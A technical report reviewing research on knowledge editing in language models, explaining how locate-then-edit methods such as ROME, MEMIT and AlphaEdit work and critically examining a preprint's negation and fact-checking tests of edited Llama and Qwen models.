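# Negation and fact-checking tests of model editing in language models

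## How a fact is edited into a language model and how success is scored

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes a small part of a trained language model's weights so that the model states a chosen new fact and otherwise behaves as before. Papers on it report success rates near 100%. In the October 2025 preprint *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues found that edited models often give the new answer even when the question is negated, and often reject the new fact when asked whether it is true. They concluded that the edits probably work through shortcuts rather than through the meaning of the edited sentence.

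Model editing is useful because some of the facts a model learns in training are wrong or go out of date, and retraining a large model to fix a few of them is very expensive. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, edited the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. By their scoring, every edit succeeded, and 94% still held when they rephrased the question.

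Researchers more often edit in a falsehood, because a model is unlikely to have learned a false answer before the edit. This report uses an example from Liu and colleagues throughout. Danielle Darrieux was a French actress, and an unedited model completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French". The edit should change the answer to "English". "French" is the old fact, and "English" is the edit target.

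### Finding the token and the layer

All nine methods that Liu and colleagues tested are locate-then-edit methods, which first find the part of the model used to recall a fact and then change the weights there. The approach goes back to ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A stack of layers updates these vectors. In each layer, an attention module carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately.

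The ROME paper looks for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, stores facts by running it three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run is clean and records every hidden state. The second adds noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The third keeps the noise but restores one hidden state from the clean run. If this also restores the right answer, that state presumably carries the fact. Apart from an unsurprising effect at the end of the prompt, the largest effects were in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where restoring one state recovered up to 8.7 points. The MLPs there accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6.

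In the example, the decisive token is therefore the last piece of "Darrieux", and the decisive layer is somewhere in the middle of the stack. Editors do not normally repeat the tracing for each new fact. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, a choice that *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) attributes to averaged tracing results. Liu and colleagues took their layers from EasyEdit, a public code library.

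### Computing the change

An MLP contains two weight matrices, and the edit changes the second, $W$, which maps a vector $k$ to a vector $m = Wk$. Locate-then-edit methods treat $W$ as a lookup table in which the key $k$ identifies the subject and the value $m$ holds what the model recalls about it. The edit should make $W$ return a different value for Darrieux's key.

To get the key $k$, the editor runs the model on texts that end in "Danielle Darrieux" and records the vector that enters $W$ at the last token. ROME averages this vector over about 50 short random openings so that the key does not depend on one particular context. Because the model processes text from left to right, nothing after the name can affect $k$, so the key is the same whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not".

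To find the new value, the editor freezes all the weights and replaces the output of the MLP at the decisive token with a trial vector. It then improves that vector by gradient descent, a series of small steps that each reduce an error. The error is low when the model gives "English" a high probability after the full prompt. ROME adds a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Danielle Darrieux is a", so that the model still describes her as an actress. The full prompt contains the word "is", so that word influences the new value. But the error has no term for what the model should do with a different continuation, such as "is not".

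What remains is to find a change $D$ to the weights that makes $(W + D)k$ close to the new $m$ while other keys keep their outputs. In the form that Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give for current methods, with the letters adapted, the objective is

$$D = \arg\min_{D'} \left( \lVert (W + D')K_1 - M_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert (W + D')K_0 - M_0 \rVert^2 \right)$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the facts to edit, and the columns of $M_1$ are the new values from gradient descent. $K_0$ holds the keys of the knowledge to keep, and $M_0 = WK_0$ holds the values that the layer already returns for them. The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squared entries, and $\arg\min$ picks the change $D'$ that makes the total smallest. The term with $K_1$ favours changes that lead the model to answer "English" for Darrieux, and the term with $K_0$ penalises changes to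 the knowledge to keep. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so editors estimate $K_0$ from roughly 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$D = R K_1^{\top} (K_0 K_0^{\top} + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W K_1$$

$R$ is the gap between the values the editor wants and the values the layer gives now; the sign $\top$ turns columns into rows. For a single edit with key $k$ and gap $r$, and with $C$ short for $K_0K_0^{\top}$, a little algebra gives the effect of the edit on any other vector $q$ that enters the layer:

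$$Dq = \frac{k^{\top} C^{-1} q}{1 + k^{\top} C^{-1} k}\, r$$

The edit shifts the layer's output along the same line $r$ for every input, by an amount that depends only on how much $q$ resembles $k$, so the edited layer reacts to the name. Any sensitivity to the rest of the sentence has to come from later layers, which ROME leaves unchanged.

That resemblance is fragile. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured it in Llama 2, with the original key scoring 1.0. Rephrasing the subject generally lowered the score to below 0.4, and putting a long unrelated passage in front lowered it to between 0.2 and 0.9. In their example, an edit that places Slovenia in Antarctica often fails when the prompt uses "Republic of Slovenia" instead.

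### The nine methods and the shared set-up

ROME edits one fact at a time and requires an exact match to the new value. MEMIT, the method from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, requires only a close match, which allows it to insert thousands of facts in one calculation. It also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT otherwise have the same goal of preserving old associations while memorising new ones.

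AlphaEdit drops the $K_0$ term and instead projects the change onto the null space of $K_0$, the set of changes that leave the outputs for all those keys unchanged. It also adds a term that protects earlier edits. The other seven methods are RECT, EMMET, PMET, PRUNE, AdaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT-LTI. All of them are locate-then-edit methods, so the tests provide little evidence about editors that leave the weights alone and store new facts in an added module.

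Liu and colleagues ran the nine methods on two fairly small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct from Meta and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from Alibaba, with four datasets:

- Multi-CounterFact comes from CounterFact, the ROME team's collection of 21,919 records, whose edit targets are always false. The Darrieux edit is one of its cases.
- ZsRE consists of questions with answers, and its edits mostly put in true facts.
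- Wiki-CounterFact is another set of counterfactual statements, from a 2024 survey of knowledge editing.
- MQuAKE was made for questions that take several steps of reasoning, though here it supplies single facts.

For each dataset, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, so the same weights were updated twenty times in a row. This follows the AlphaEdit experiments and is a demanding setup. In those experiments, 2,000 edits to Llama 3 left MEMIT with a success rate of 65.7% on CounterFact, against 98.9% for AlphaEdit. Liu and colleagues extended AlphaEdit's protection of earlier edits to the other methods, which probably explains why MEMIT reaches 99.6% on Multi-CounterFact in their tests under the same kind of score. This change favors the older methods in the comparison. Because the tests use heavily edited models, a single careful edit might do better where these models fail.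 For the exact prompts, the preprint refers readers to a code repository.

### How papers score an edit

The main metric in this literature is efficacy, the share of edits after which the model gives the edit target on the edited query. Two versions are in use, and they can give very different results.

The probability-based score counts an edit as a success when the model finds the edit target more probable than the old fact:

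$$P(\text{English} \mid \text{query}) > P(\text{French} \mid \text{query})$$

When an answer has several tokens, Liu and colleagues compare the average loss per token, which is lower for the more probable answer. ZsRE has no old fact to compare with, so the score there measures how closely the output matches the edit target. The exact-match score is stricter on all four datasets because it requires the generated tokens to equal the edit target.

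Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unedited model gives these probabilities for the next word after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", and that an edit shifts them as follows:

| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| French | 70% | 5% |
| English | 1% | 30% |
| German | 2% | 45% |
| anything else | 27% | 20% |

"English" now beats "French" by 30% to 5%, so the edit passes the probability-based score. A model that picks the most probable word will nevertheless answer "German", and the edit fails exact match. (Exact match can err the other way too. A model that answers "the English language" has got the point and still fails.)

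Real edits show the same gap. In *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025), one pass of MEMIT reaches 94% on the looser measure, labelled "success", and 87% on the stricter one, labelled "accuracy". On rephrased queries the figures are 67% and 30%. For MEMIT on Llama 3 and Wiki-CounterFact, Liu and colleagues report 94.6% by probability and 77.5% by exact match. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, a later version of the NAMET paper, had already called the probability comparison too loose and asked for the actual output to be checked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* found that even an output check can overstate success if the test uses teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct preceding tokens of the answer.

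Either version of the score should be compared with the unedited model's score. In the AlphaEdit experiments, Llama 3 scored 7.9% on CounterFact but 37.0% on ZsRE before any edit, so a high ZsRE score after editing partly reflects what the model could already do.

Efficacy is also cheap to obtain by itself. When the ROME team simply fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on each new fact, they got 100% efficacy, and the model then preferred the new answer for about nine in ten queries about similar subjects that should have stayed the same. For this reason papers usually report two companion scores:

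- The paraphrase score repeats the efficacy test on rewordings of the query, such as a question about which language Darrieux spoke as a child.
- The neighbourhood score, or specificity, uses queries about related subjects that share the old fact, such as other native speakers of French. The model passes when it still prefers "French".

On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9% for efficacy, 99.1% for paraphrases and 78.9% for neighbours, compared with 83.0% for neighbours in the unedited model. By these measures, model editing looks close to solved. Some papers also check the model's free text, for instance whether it repeats itself and whether its vocabulary fits the new fact.

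### What the scores leave untested

An edit could teach a model only to link "Darrieux" to "English", so that it outputs "English" whenever the name appears, whatever the rest of the sentence says. This model would pass the efficacy and paraphrase tests, because every prompt in them names Darrieux and has "English" as its right answer. It would also pass the neighbourhood test, because those prompts name other people. A model that had actually learned the new fact would get the same results on all three tests.

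CounterFact was designed to separate robust storage of a fact from "superficial regurgitation of target words". Its neighbourhood queries detect an editor that makes a model output "English" for everybody, but not one that makes it output "English" for any question about Darrieux. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports a related problem called "surface compliance", in which editors reach high benchmark scores by mimicking the target output while leaving the model's earlier beliefs in place.

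Liu and colleagues blame a lack of negative examples. A negative example here would be a query about Darrieux herself to which "English" is the wrong answer, and none of the three standard scores uses one.

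## Asking edited models the negated question

The simplest negative example for the Darrieux edit is the same query with a "not" in it. If the edit has taught a model that her mother tongue is English, the model should complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with some other language. Liu and colleagues gave their edited models queries like this. They also tried putting the "not" in the sentence used for the edit instead of the query.

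### Four combinations of edit and query

The edit sentence and the test query can each be positive (P) or negated (N), which gives four conditions. In each condition's label, the first letter refers to the edit and the second to the query. All the sentences below begin with "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux".

| Condition | Edit sentence | Test query | What a model that had learned the edit should answer |
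|---|---|---|---|
| PP | ... is English | ... is | "English" |
| PN | ... is English | ... is not | any other language, such as "French" |
| NN | ... is not English | ... is not | "English", or another language that was not her mother tongue |
| NP | ... is not English | ... is | "French", since the edit gives no reason to drop it |

PP is the standard efficacy test, and Liu and colleagues added the other three. In all four, they counted how often the output exactly matched "English". A high count is good in PP but bad in PN and NP, where they call it a hallucination score. NN is less clear-cut than their scoring suggests, because "Japanese" would also be a correct answer.

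The negated edits are also odd because an editor that conveyed their meaning would have almost nothing to change. CounterFact's edit targets are always false, so "is not English" is a true sentence, and a model that answers "French" is already consistent with it.

To sum up the four scores, Liu and colleagues subtract each opposed condition from each matching one and average the four differences. They call the result rectified efficacy, and it simplifies to

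$$\frac{(PP - PN) + (PP - NP) + (NN - PN) + (NN - NP)}{4} = \frac{PP + NN - PN - NP}{2}$$

A model scores 100 if it always gives the edit target in the matching conditions and never in the opposed ones. It scores 0 if it gives the target equally often in all four conditions, but also if the edit had no effect, so this score means little without the PP score.

### What the edited models answered

For MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Multi-CounterFact, the calculation is (98.2 + 97.8 − 69.4 − 81.5) / 2, or about 22.6. The same method gave these exact-match results, in percent, on the four datasets:

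| Dataset | PP | PN | NN | NP | Rectified efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 22.6 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 9.9 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 26.7 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 50.7 |

The other eight methods follow the same pattern. After a positive edit, the Llama models answered the negated query with the edit target in 67% to 77% of cases on Multi-CounterFact, 83% to 89% on ZsRE and 52% to 65% on MQuAKE. (Some of the averages printed in the preprint do not match their own rows. For PMET on ZsRE it gives a rectified efficacy of 9.4, but the four scores work out to 6.3.)

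The ZsRE figures look the worst but are the hardest to interpret. Llama 3 already scored 37% on ZsRE before any edit, so some of the edit targets are answers the model would have given anyway.

Wiki-CounterFact is the exception, with PN scores of only 4% to 8%, which contradicts the preprint's statement that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. For every method, both PN and NP are lower on Wiki-CounterFact than on any other dataset, although the preprint says hallucination scores are usually higher there. That statement may be a mistaken reference to rectified efficacy, which is highest on Wiki-CounterFact.

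Results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are similar but less clear, because many of the edits failed. PN ranges from 52% to 75% on Multi-CounterFact and from 2% to 15% on Wiki-CounterFact. The 2% is for MEMIT-LTI, which also scored only 6.4% on the ordinary PP test, so its low PN reflects failed edits rather than a grasp of negation.

### When the two scores disagree

Wiki-CounterFact is no longer an exception under the probability-based score. The same Llama models that answered 4% to 8% of the negated queries with the edit target still assigned it a higher probability than the old fact in 76% to 81% of them.

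Both figures can be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edited model continues "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "known" at 40%, "English" at 6% and "French" at 2%. The most probable word is "known", so the output does not match the edit target, "English". But "English" is more probable than "French", so the probability-based score counts the target as the model's answer. This can easily happen with a negated sentence, because "is not" can be followed by "known", "the same as" or "only", whereas "is" almost has to be followed by a language.

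For a negated query, exact match records whether the model states the wrong answer, while the probability-based score records whether the two answers have swapped order in probability. They should swap, because if her mother tongue is English, "French" is a better ending for "is not" than "English" is. On Wiki-CounterFact, the edited models usually avoided the wrong answer without reversing the order. Liu and colleagues do not report what the models wrote instead, so it is unclear whether they responded to "not" with a sensible alternative or just with a different kind of sentence. Longer answers, which are harder to match exactly, may explain part of the lower PP score on this dataset, but they can hardly explain a fall from 77.5% to 6.2% with the same answers.

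### Why the "not" comes too late for the edited token

Liu and colleagues attribute the high PN scores to the editing objective, which ties the last token of the name to the edit target and gives the words between them little influence. The models' architecture suggests a more specific reason, described next, but it is an inference, and Liu and colleagues did not measure it.

The key $k$ at "Darrieux" is the same for both queries, so the edited layer's output at that token is the same too, and the edit has its full effect there however the sentence continues. The same is true at each edited layer when the edit is spread over several, as in MEMIT. The edited weights also process the word "not", but the size of the shift there depends on how much the vector for "not" resembles Darrieux's key, and there is little reason to expect a close resemblance.

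The model can process the two queries differently only in later computation, where attention at "is" and "not" has to read the planted value and use it differently. Editing methods do not train this step, because the loss they minimise has no term for the negated query.

However, the same constraint applies to facts learned in pretraining. Before the edit, the state at "Darrieux" that leads to "French" is also the same for both queries. If an unedited model can still avoid "French" after "is not", then its later layers can handle the negation, and the question is why they fail on edited facts. If it cannot, the PN score reflects a weakness the model had before the edit. The argument also applies only when "not" follows the name. In "Which language is not the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux?", "not" comes before the name and can affect the key.

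### The missing baseline

Liu and colleagues give no results for the unedited models on negated queries, so readers cannot use the PN score to distinguish damage caused by editing from a general difficulty with negation.

For comparison, it would help to have the unedited model complete "is not" and count how often it repeats its own answer, "French", and how often it already produces "English". "Not English" is a natural thing to write about a French actress, and an unedited model that produced it would add to the PN score.

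Researchers have known for years that language models have difficulty with negation. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes LAMA-Neg, a dataset that Kassner and Schütze made in 2020 by adding "not" to factual fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "Einstein was not born in". Any answer except the original one counts as right. Kassner and Schütze concluded that pretraining does not teach models enough about negation.

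The closest result to the missing baseline is in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a year after Liu and colleagues' preprint. Yoon, Lim and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted a negation, and checked whether the answer changed. Averaged over their benchmarks, eight unedited models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40%. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the Llama model that Liu and colleagues edited, did worst, at 71%.

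One of the benchmarks uses completions of the same form as the Darrieux query, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". On these, the unedited Llama 3.1 gave the same answer with and without the negation in 86.5% of cases. A model edited with MEMIT on Multi-CounterFact gave the edit target for 98.2% of positive queries and 69.4% of negated ones, so about 70% of the edits that passed the ordinary test also produced the target under negation. By this rough comparison, models handle negation no worse on edited facts than on unedited ones, and perhaps a little better.

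The comparison is rough because the Llama versions differ and so does the scoring. Yoon and colleagues used another language model as a judge, which accepts reworded answers that exact match would reject. They also mixed "not" with "n't", "never" and "by no means", and they tested true facts that the model learned in training. Still, the gap is large, and it would have to reverse before the PN scores became evidence that editing makes negation harder.

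### How negation fails in an unedited model

Unedited models do respond to the word "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested models without instruction training on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and its positive counterpart. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on 95.2% of the positive prompts and 50.5% of the negated ones. Adding the negation moved its preference in the right direction in 97.4% of the pairs, but often not far enough to change the outcome.

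The researchers traced the problem to attention in the middle and later layers, which promotes words associated with "amphibian" (such as "frog") regardless of the "not". When they blocked this attention, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to up to 67.8%. Zhou and colleagues call these attention heads shortcuts, and in the open model OLMo 2 they found signs that the bias forms early in pretraining. A model can therefore have a shortcut before it is edited, which would produce high PN scores even if the edit added none.

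Both studies also suggest why the Darrieux query is especially hard. In "not an amphibian", early layers carry the "not" forward to "amphibian", where the model can combine the two. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", Yoon and colleagues found that the effect of "not" passes mainly through words like "the capital of" and hardly at all directly to the end of the prompt. But in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not", no words follow the "not", so its effect can't pass through later words in either way. Consistent with this, all eight models changed their answers less often on the completions than on PopQA, a set of factual questions in which the "not" comes before the name (for Llama 3.1, 13.5% against 43.3%). The facts in the two sets also differ, so word order may not be the whole reason.

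Edits may make the problem worse. In Gemma 3-12B, Yoon and colleagues found attention heads that handle negation by reading less from the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Spain". One head cut its attention to these tokens from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Models also tended to repeat answers they had been more confident of. In the Darrieux sentence, the corresponding token is her name, which is where an editor inserts a value optimised to make "English" likely. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on excess attention in later layers, and that masking the edited weights to remove this excess reverses more than 70% of edits the mask was not trained on. If an edit works by drawing extra attention and negation works by reducing it, the two would counteract each other. This is a guess, because none of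 these studies examined the internals of edited models on negated queries, and the rough baseline above does not support it.

Model size also matters, and Liu and colleagues edited models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models may handle negation better. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, the rate of changed answers rose from 39% in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 63% in the 27-billion-parameter version. *This is not a Disimprovement* (Barreto and Jana, 2025) found that within a model family, accuracy follows attention to the negation words more closely than it follows size. Either way, the PN scores of two small models are a poor guide to how edits would behave in a large one.

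### Editing with negated facts

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tried to edit Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Liu and colleagues also used, to handle negation better. Before editing it, they asked the model to judge whether statements were faithful to given information, then inserted a "not" that reversed the correct verdict. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 55.3% on question answering and from 78.3% to 45.0% on dialogue. This is a different task from completing a sentence, but it shows that the unedited model already had trouble with "not".

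Seo and colleagues then used AlphaEdit to insert up to 1,000 negated facts into layers 4 to 8. Edits based on facts from the ROME team's data slightly improved the model's judgments of negated statements and mostly left its other judgments unchanged, though on one dataset it got worse at judging positive statements. Seo and colleagues left out ROME and MEMIT because both significantly damaged positive knowledge.

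Seo and colleagues' negated facts were true rewordings of positive ones. One example rules out every genre except teen drama for *The Secret Life of Bees*. An editing method that ignored every "not" and linked the title to "teen drama" would still leave the model with the right association. In Liu and colleagues' negated edits, ignoring the "not" would leave the model with a false one. The modest gains in Seo and colleagues' experiment therefore cannot show whether an edit preserves the meaning of a negation.

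The NP condition can, and it largely avoids the baseline problem. Its edit sentence is negated ("The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English"), but its query is not ("The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is"). In the AlphaEdit experiments, unedited Llama 3 preferred the false answer on only 7.9% of CounterFact queries. After Liu and colleagues edited in true negated sentences, the models preferred the false answer those sentences denied on 92% to 96% of queries by the same kind of score, depending on the method. By exact match, they gave that answer on 76% to 86%.

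A general weakness with negation may still contribute during the edit. Gradient descent computes the new value by optimizing a vector to make "English" likely after "is not". If the model hardly distinguishes "is not" from "is", the easiest vector to find will make "English" likely after both, and again no term in the error prevents this. But the false answer was rare before the edit, so the editing method produced it. This makes NP stronger evidence against the editing methods than PN, although the PN result is more intuitive.

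Ordinary finetuning, in which a model trains further on whole texts, sometimes fails in a similar way. Mayne and colleagues (May 2026) finetuned on documents that flag a claim as false, and belief in the claim rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. When the documents instead used wording such as "did not win", belief was 0% for one of the two claims they tested and 7% for the other. Putting the negation inside the claim seems to be much more effective at preventing belief than attaching a warning to it.

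The negated edits also have their "not" inside the claim, but they still fail. This suggests that gradient training can learn such a negation and that something in the editing procedure loses it. One likely reason is that the two procedures score different words. Finetuning normally trains the model to predict every word of a document, including the "not", and can adjust weights throughout the network. A locate-then-edit method treats "is not" as fixed context, scores only the word "English", and stores the result under a key that the "not" cannot affect.

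Two claims are a small sample, and the set-ups differ in other ways. Mayne and colleagues used many documents for a claim, whereas an editor works from one short sentence and, in these tests, makes 2,000 edits to the same weights. Mayne and colleagues also measured belief, while Liu and colleagues counted a single completion. It would be fairer to finetune Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the negated edit sentences themselves and then give it the same positive queries.

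## Asking edited models whether the new fact is true

Language models have trouble with "not" even before editing, which makes the negation results hard to interpret. In their second test, which contains no negation, Liu and colleagues joined the query and the edit target into a statement, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked the edited model whether it was true.

### What the model has to do

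The instructions told the model to act as "a strict fact-checker", to rely only on its own knowledge and to reply only "True" or "False". For ZsRE, Liu and colleagues rewrote each question and its answer as a statement, such as "Watts Humphrey attended the Illinois Institute of Technology".

In the completion test, the right answer is the word that the editor optimised the model to produce. Here, "English" is already in the prompt and the right answer is "True", which the edit didn't target. Being more likely to output "English" after the name therefore doesn't help the model. It has to retrieve her mother tongue, compare it with the language in the statement and output whether they match.

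Liu and colleagues consider the two tasks about equally difficult, so they take a large gap between the scores as a sign of shortcuts. In ordinary finetuning, judging whether a fact is true seems easier than stating it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) finetuned eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact as correct before they could produce it. An edited model that states a fact but rejects it when asked whether it is true shows the opposite pattern.

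The comparison is loose because Davidson and colleagues let their models reason before answering, and the facts they invented contradicted nothing the models had already learned. Unedited models can also be inconsistent in this way. *RankAlign* (2025) cites earlier work in which models rejected their own answers when asked to judge them.

The instructions might also weaken the edit. They come before the subject, so they can change the key that the edit depends on. Yan and colleagues found that a long unrelated passage before the subject changed the key in Llama 2. The fact-checking instructions are short, so their effect may be small. Liu and colleagues could have tested for this effect by asking the model for the ordinary completion after the same instructions.

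### Accuracy compared with efficacy

The table gives exact-match efficacy first and fact-checking accuracy second, in percent, for three of the nine methods.

| Model and dataset | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | EMMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 → 64.6 | 95.6 → 76.5 | 97.0 → 46.1 |
| Llama, ZsRE | 95.5 → 64.4 | 94.2 → 70.9 | 95.4 → 64.6 |
| Llama, Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 → 60.9 | 65.4 → 65.8 | 65.1 → 64.1 |
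| Llama, MQuAKE | 96.7 → 32.8 | 91.4 → 33.5 | 77.9 → 16.3 |
| Qwen, Multi-CounterFact | 93.4 → 37.3 | 86.0 → 31.2 | 87.5 → 27.0 |
| Qwen, ZsRE | 96.5 → 48.8 | 82.4 → 47.3 | 84.4 → 45.6 |
| Qwen, Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0 → 13.6 | 42.0 → 16.8 | 10.8 → 14.7 |
| Qwen, MQuAKE | 69.9 → 14.9 | 14.2 → 16.8 | 38.2 → 74.1 |

Across all nine methods, accuracy is lower than efficacy in 67 of the 72 comparisons, usually by a wide margin. But the preprint's claim that every method drops significantly is too strong. AlphaEdit and EMMET hardly change on Wiki-CounterFact with Llama, partly because few of their edits passed exact match to begin with. By the probability-based score, though, both have 92.4% efficacy there.

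Three of the five exceptions are on Qwen and start from an efficacy below 15%, so they had little room to fall. The strangest is EMMET on MQuAKE, which rises from 38.2% to 74.1% while the other eight methods score between 12% and 17%. This result could be a misprint, or the edits may have made the model answer "True" to almost anything.

One possible explanation for the low accuracy is that most of these edits are false. A model might store the new mother tongue and still retain the fact that Darrieux was a French actress, which would be some reason to answer "False" in a strict fact-check. If this were the main cause, accuracy should be higher on ZsRE, where most edits are true. Qwen's accuracy is higher there, at 46% to 55% compared with 27% to 37% on Multi-CounterFact, but Llama's average accuracy is about the same on both datasets.

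### How Liu and colleagues counted the answers

Accuracy is the share of "True" answers. Liu and colleagues dropped items for which the unedited model gave no clear "True" or "False", and items for which the model answered "True" both before and after the edit. The second exclusion is sensible, because an editor should get no credit for a fact that the model already accepted. But they mention no such exclusion for items that went from "True" to "False", so these apparently count as failures.

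Here is how the rule would work on 100 invented items:

| Answer before → after the edit | Items | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "False" → "True" | 42 | success |
| "False" → "False" | 28 | failure |
| "True" → "False" | 5 | failure |
| "True" → "True" | 20 | dropped |
| no clear answer before | 5 | dropped |

Under the rule that Liu and colleagues used, the accuracy is 42 out of 75, or 56%. An item that began as "True" can lower this score but never raise it. The accuracy would be 62 out of 95, or 65%, if every item with a clear first answer counted, and 42 out of 70, or 60%, if only the items that began as "False" counted.

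How much this matters depends on how many edit targets the models accepted before editing, which Liu and colleagues do not report. The number could be large. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) notes that unedited models often already give high scores to the edit targets. The MQuAKE statement that Liu and colleagues print as an example, that Kanye West has a child called North West, is true.

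The rule also changes the score that guessing would produce. Suppose a model answers "True" half the time and its answers before and after the edit are unrelated. Each of the four combinations then makes up a quarter of the items, the rule excludes one quarter, and the accuracy is 33% rather than 50%. On MQuAKE with Llama, seven of the nine methods score between 31.6% and 34.2%. This may be a coincidence, but the published figures are also consistent with the edited models more or less guessing.

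On the other hand, an edit with no effect at all would score about 0%, because the model would repeat its earlier "False" on every item that counts. MEMIT's 64.6% on Multi-CounterFact therefore means that the Llama model changed its verdict from "False" to "True" on almost two-thirds of the counted statements, although no edit mentioned the word "True". It is a poor result next to 98.2%, but it is hard to explain if the edits did nothing except make the model output "English". (The two percentages also cover different items, since efficacy includes the ones that the accuracy score leaves out.)

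### The missing question about the old fact

All the statements in the test assert the new fact, so an edited model would score 100% by always answering "True" and 0% by always answering "False". Accuracy therefore reflects both the effect of the edit and any general tendency to give one answer over the other. A difference in this tendency could explain why Qwen does so much worse than Llama with the same methods and datasets.

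Liu and colleagues also never asked about the old fact. A model that had replaced "French" with "English" should reject the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is French. Davidson and colleagues found that finetuned models often fail to reject the old fact. They taught models an invented fact, then trained them on the same sentences with a different answer. The models stated the new answer, but when asked to verify each answer, they accepted both. Such a model would do very well on a test that contains only new facts, so Liu and colleagues' scores, though poor, could overstate how completely an edit replaces a fact.

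Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already used a better-balanced test in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* They edited true answers into three models, including Llama 3, using only questions that the model had got wrong before the edit. Selecting questions at that stage avoids the lopsided exclusions described above. They then asked one question whose answer was yes ("Is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago?") and one whose answer was no, which named the model's earlier wrong answer, Pierrepont Hill.

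Huang and colleagues averaged the scores on these two questions with scores on rephrased, multiple-choice and reversed ones. ROME, MEMIT and the other methods that store the fact in the model or in an added module improved the average only slightly or made it worse. Putting the new fact in the prompt was the only method that did clearly better.

Edits looked sturdier in another of their tests, where they told the model up to ten times that its answer was wrong and asked whether the new fact was true. ROME and MEMIT edits in Llama 3 held up almost unchanged. However, the right reply was always "Yes", so a model that generally tends to answer "Yes" would also pass.

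### Whether 2,000 edits damage true-or-false answering

The 2,000 accumulated edits might also have lowered accuracy by damaging the model's general ability to answer true-or-false questions.

For AlphaEdit on Llama, this seems unlikely. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) applied up to 10,000 edits and tested the model after every 1,000 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Llama-3-8B started above 0.8 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, and fell sharply only after about 5,000 edits. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B collapsed within the first few thousand.

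There is no such reassurance for the other eight methods or for Qwen2.5-7B. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models wrote incoherent text while their efficacy scores stayed high, but could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the public code caused this. Testing each model on true-or-false statements about unedited facts, before and after the edits, would have shown how much of the drop came from general damage.

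### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Gu and colleagues ran the closest independent test in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026). They gave the model the old answer and the edit target as lettered options and had it choose one. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct originally named "Aubert" as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit target was the true answer, John Russell Hind. Each old answer came from the unedited model itself, so the test did not depend on assumptions built into a dataset about what the model knew.

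Gu and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit on 1,000 ZsRE items. Of these editors, Liu and colleagues tested only AlphaEdit. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to learn how to update the weights, and UltraEdit calculates updates without that training. The table shows how often the model produced the edit target in free generation and how often it chose the edit target over the old answer.

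| | Free generation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

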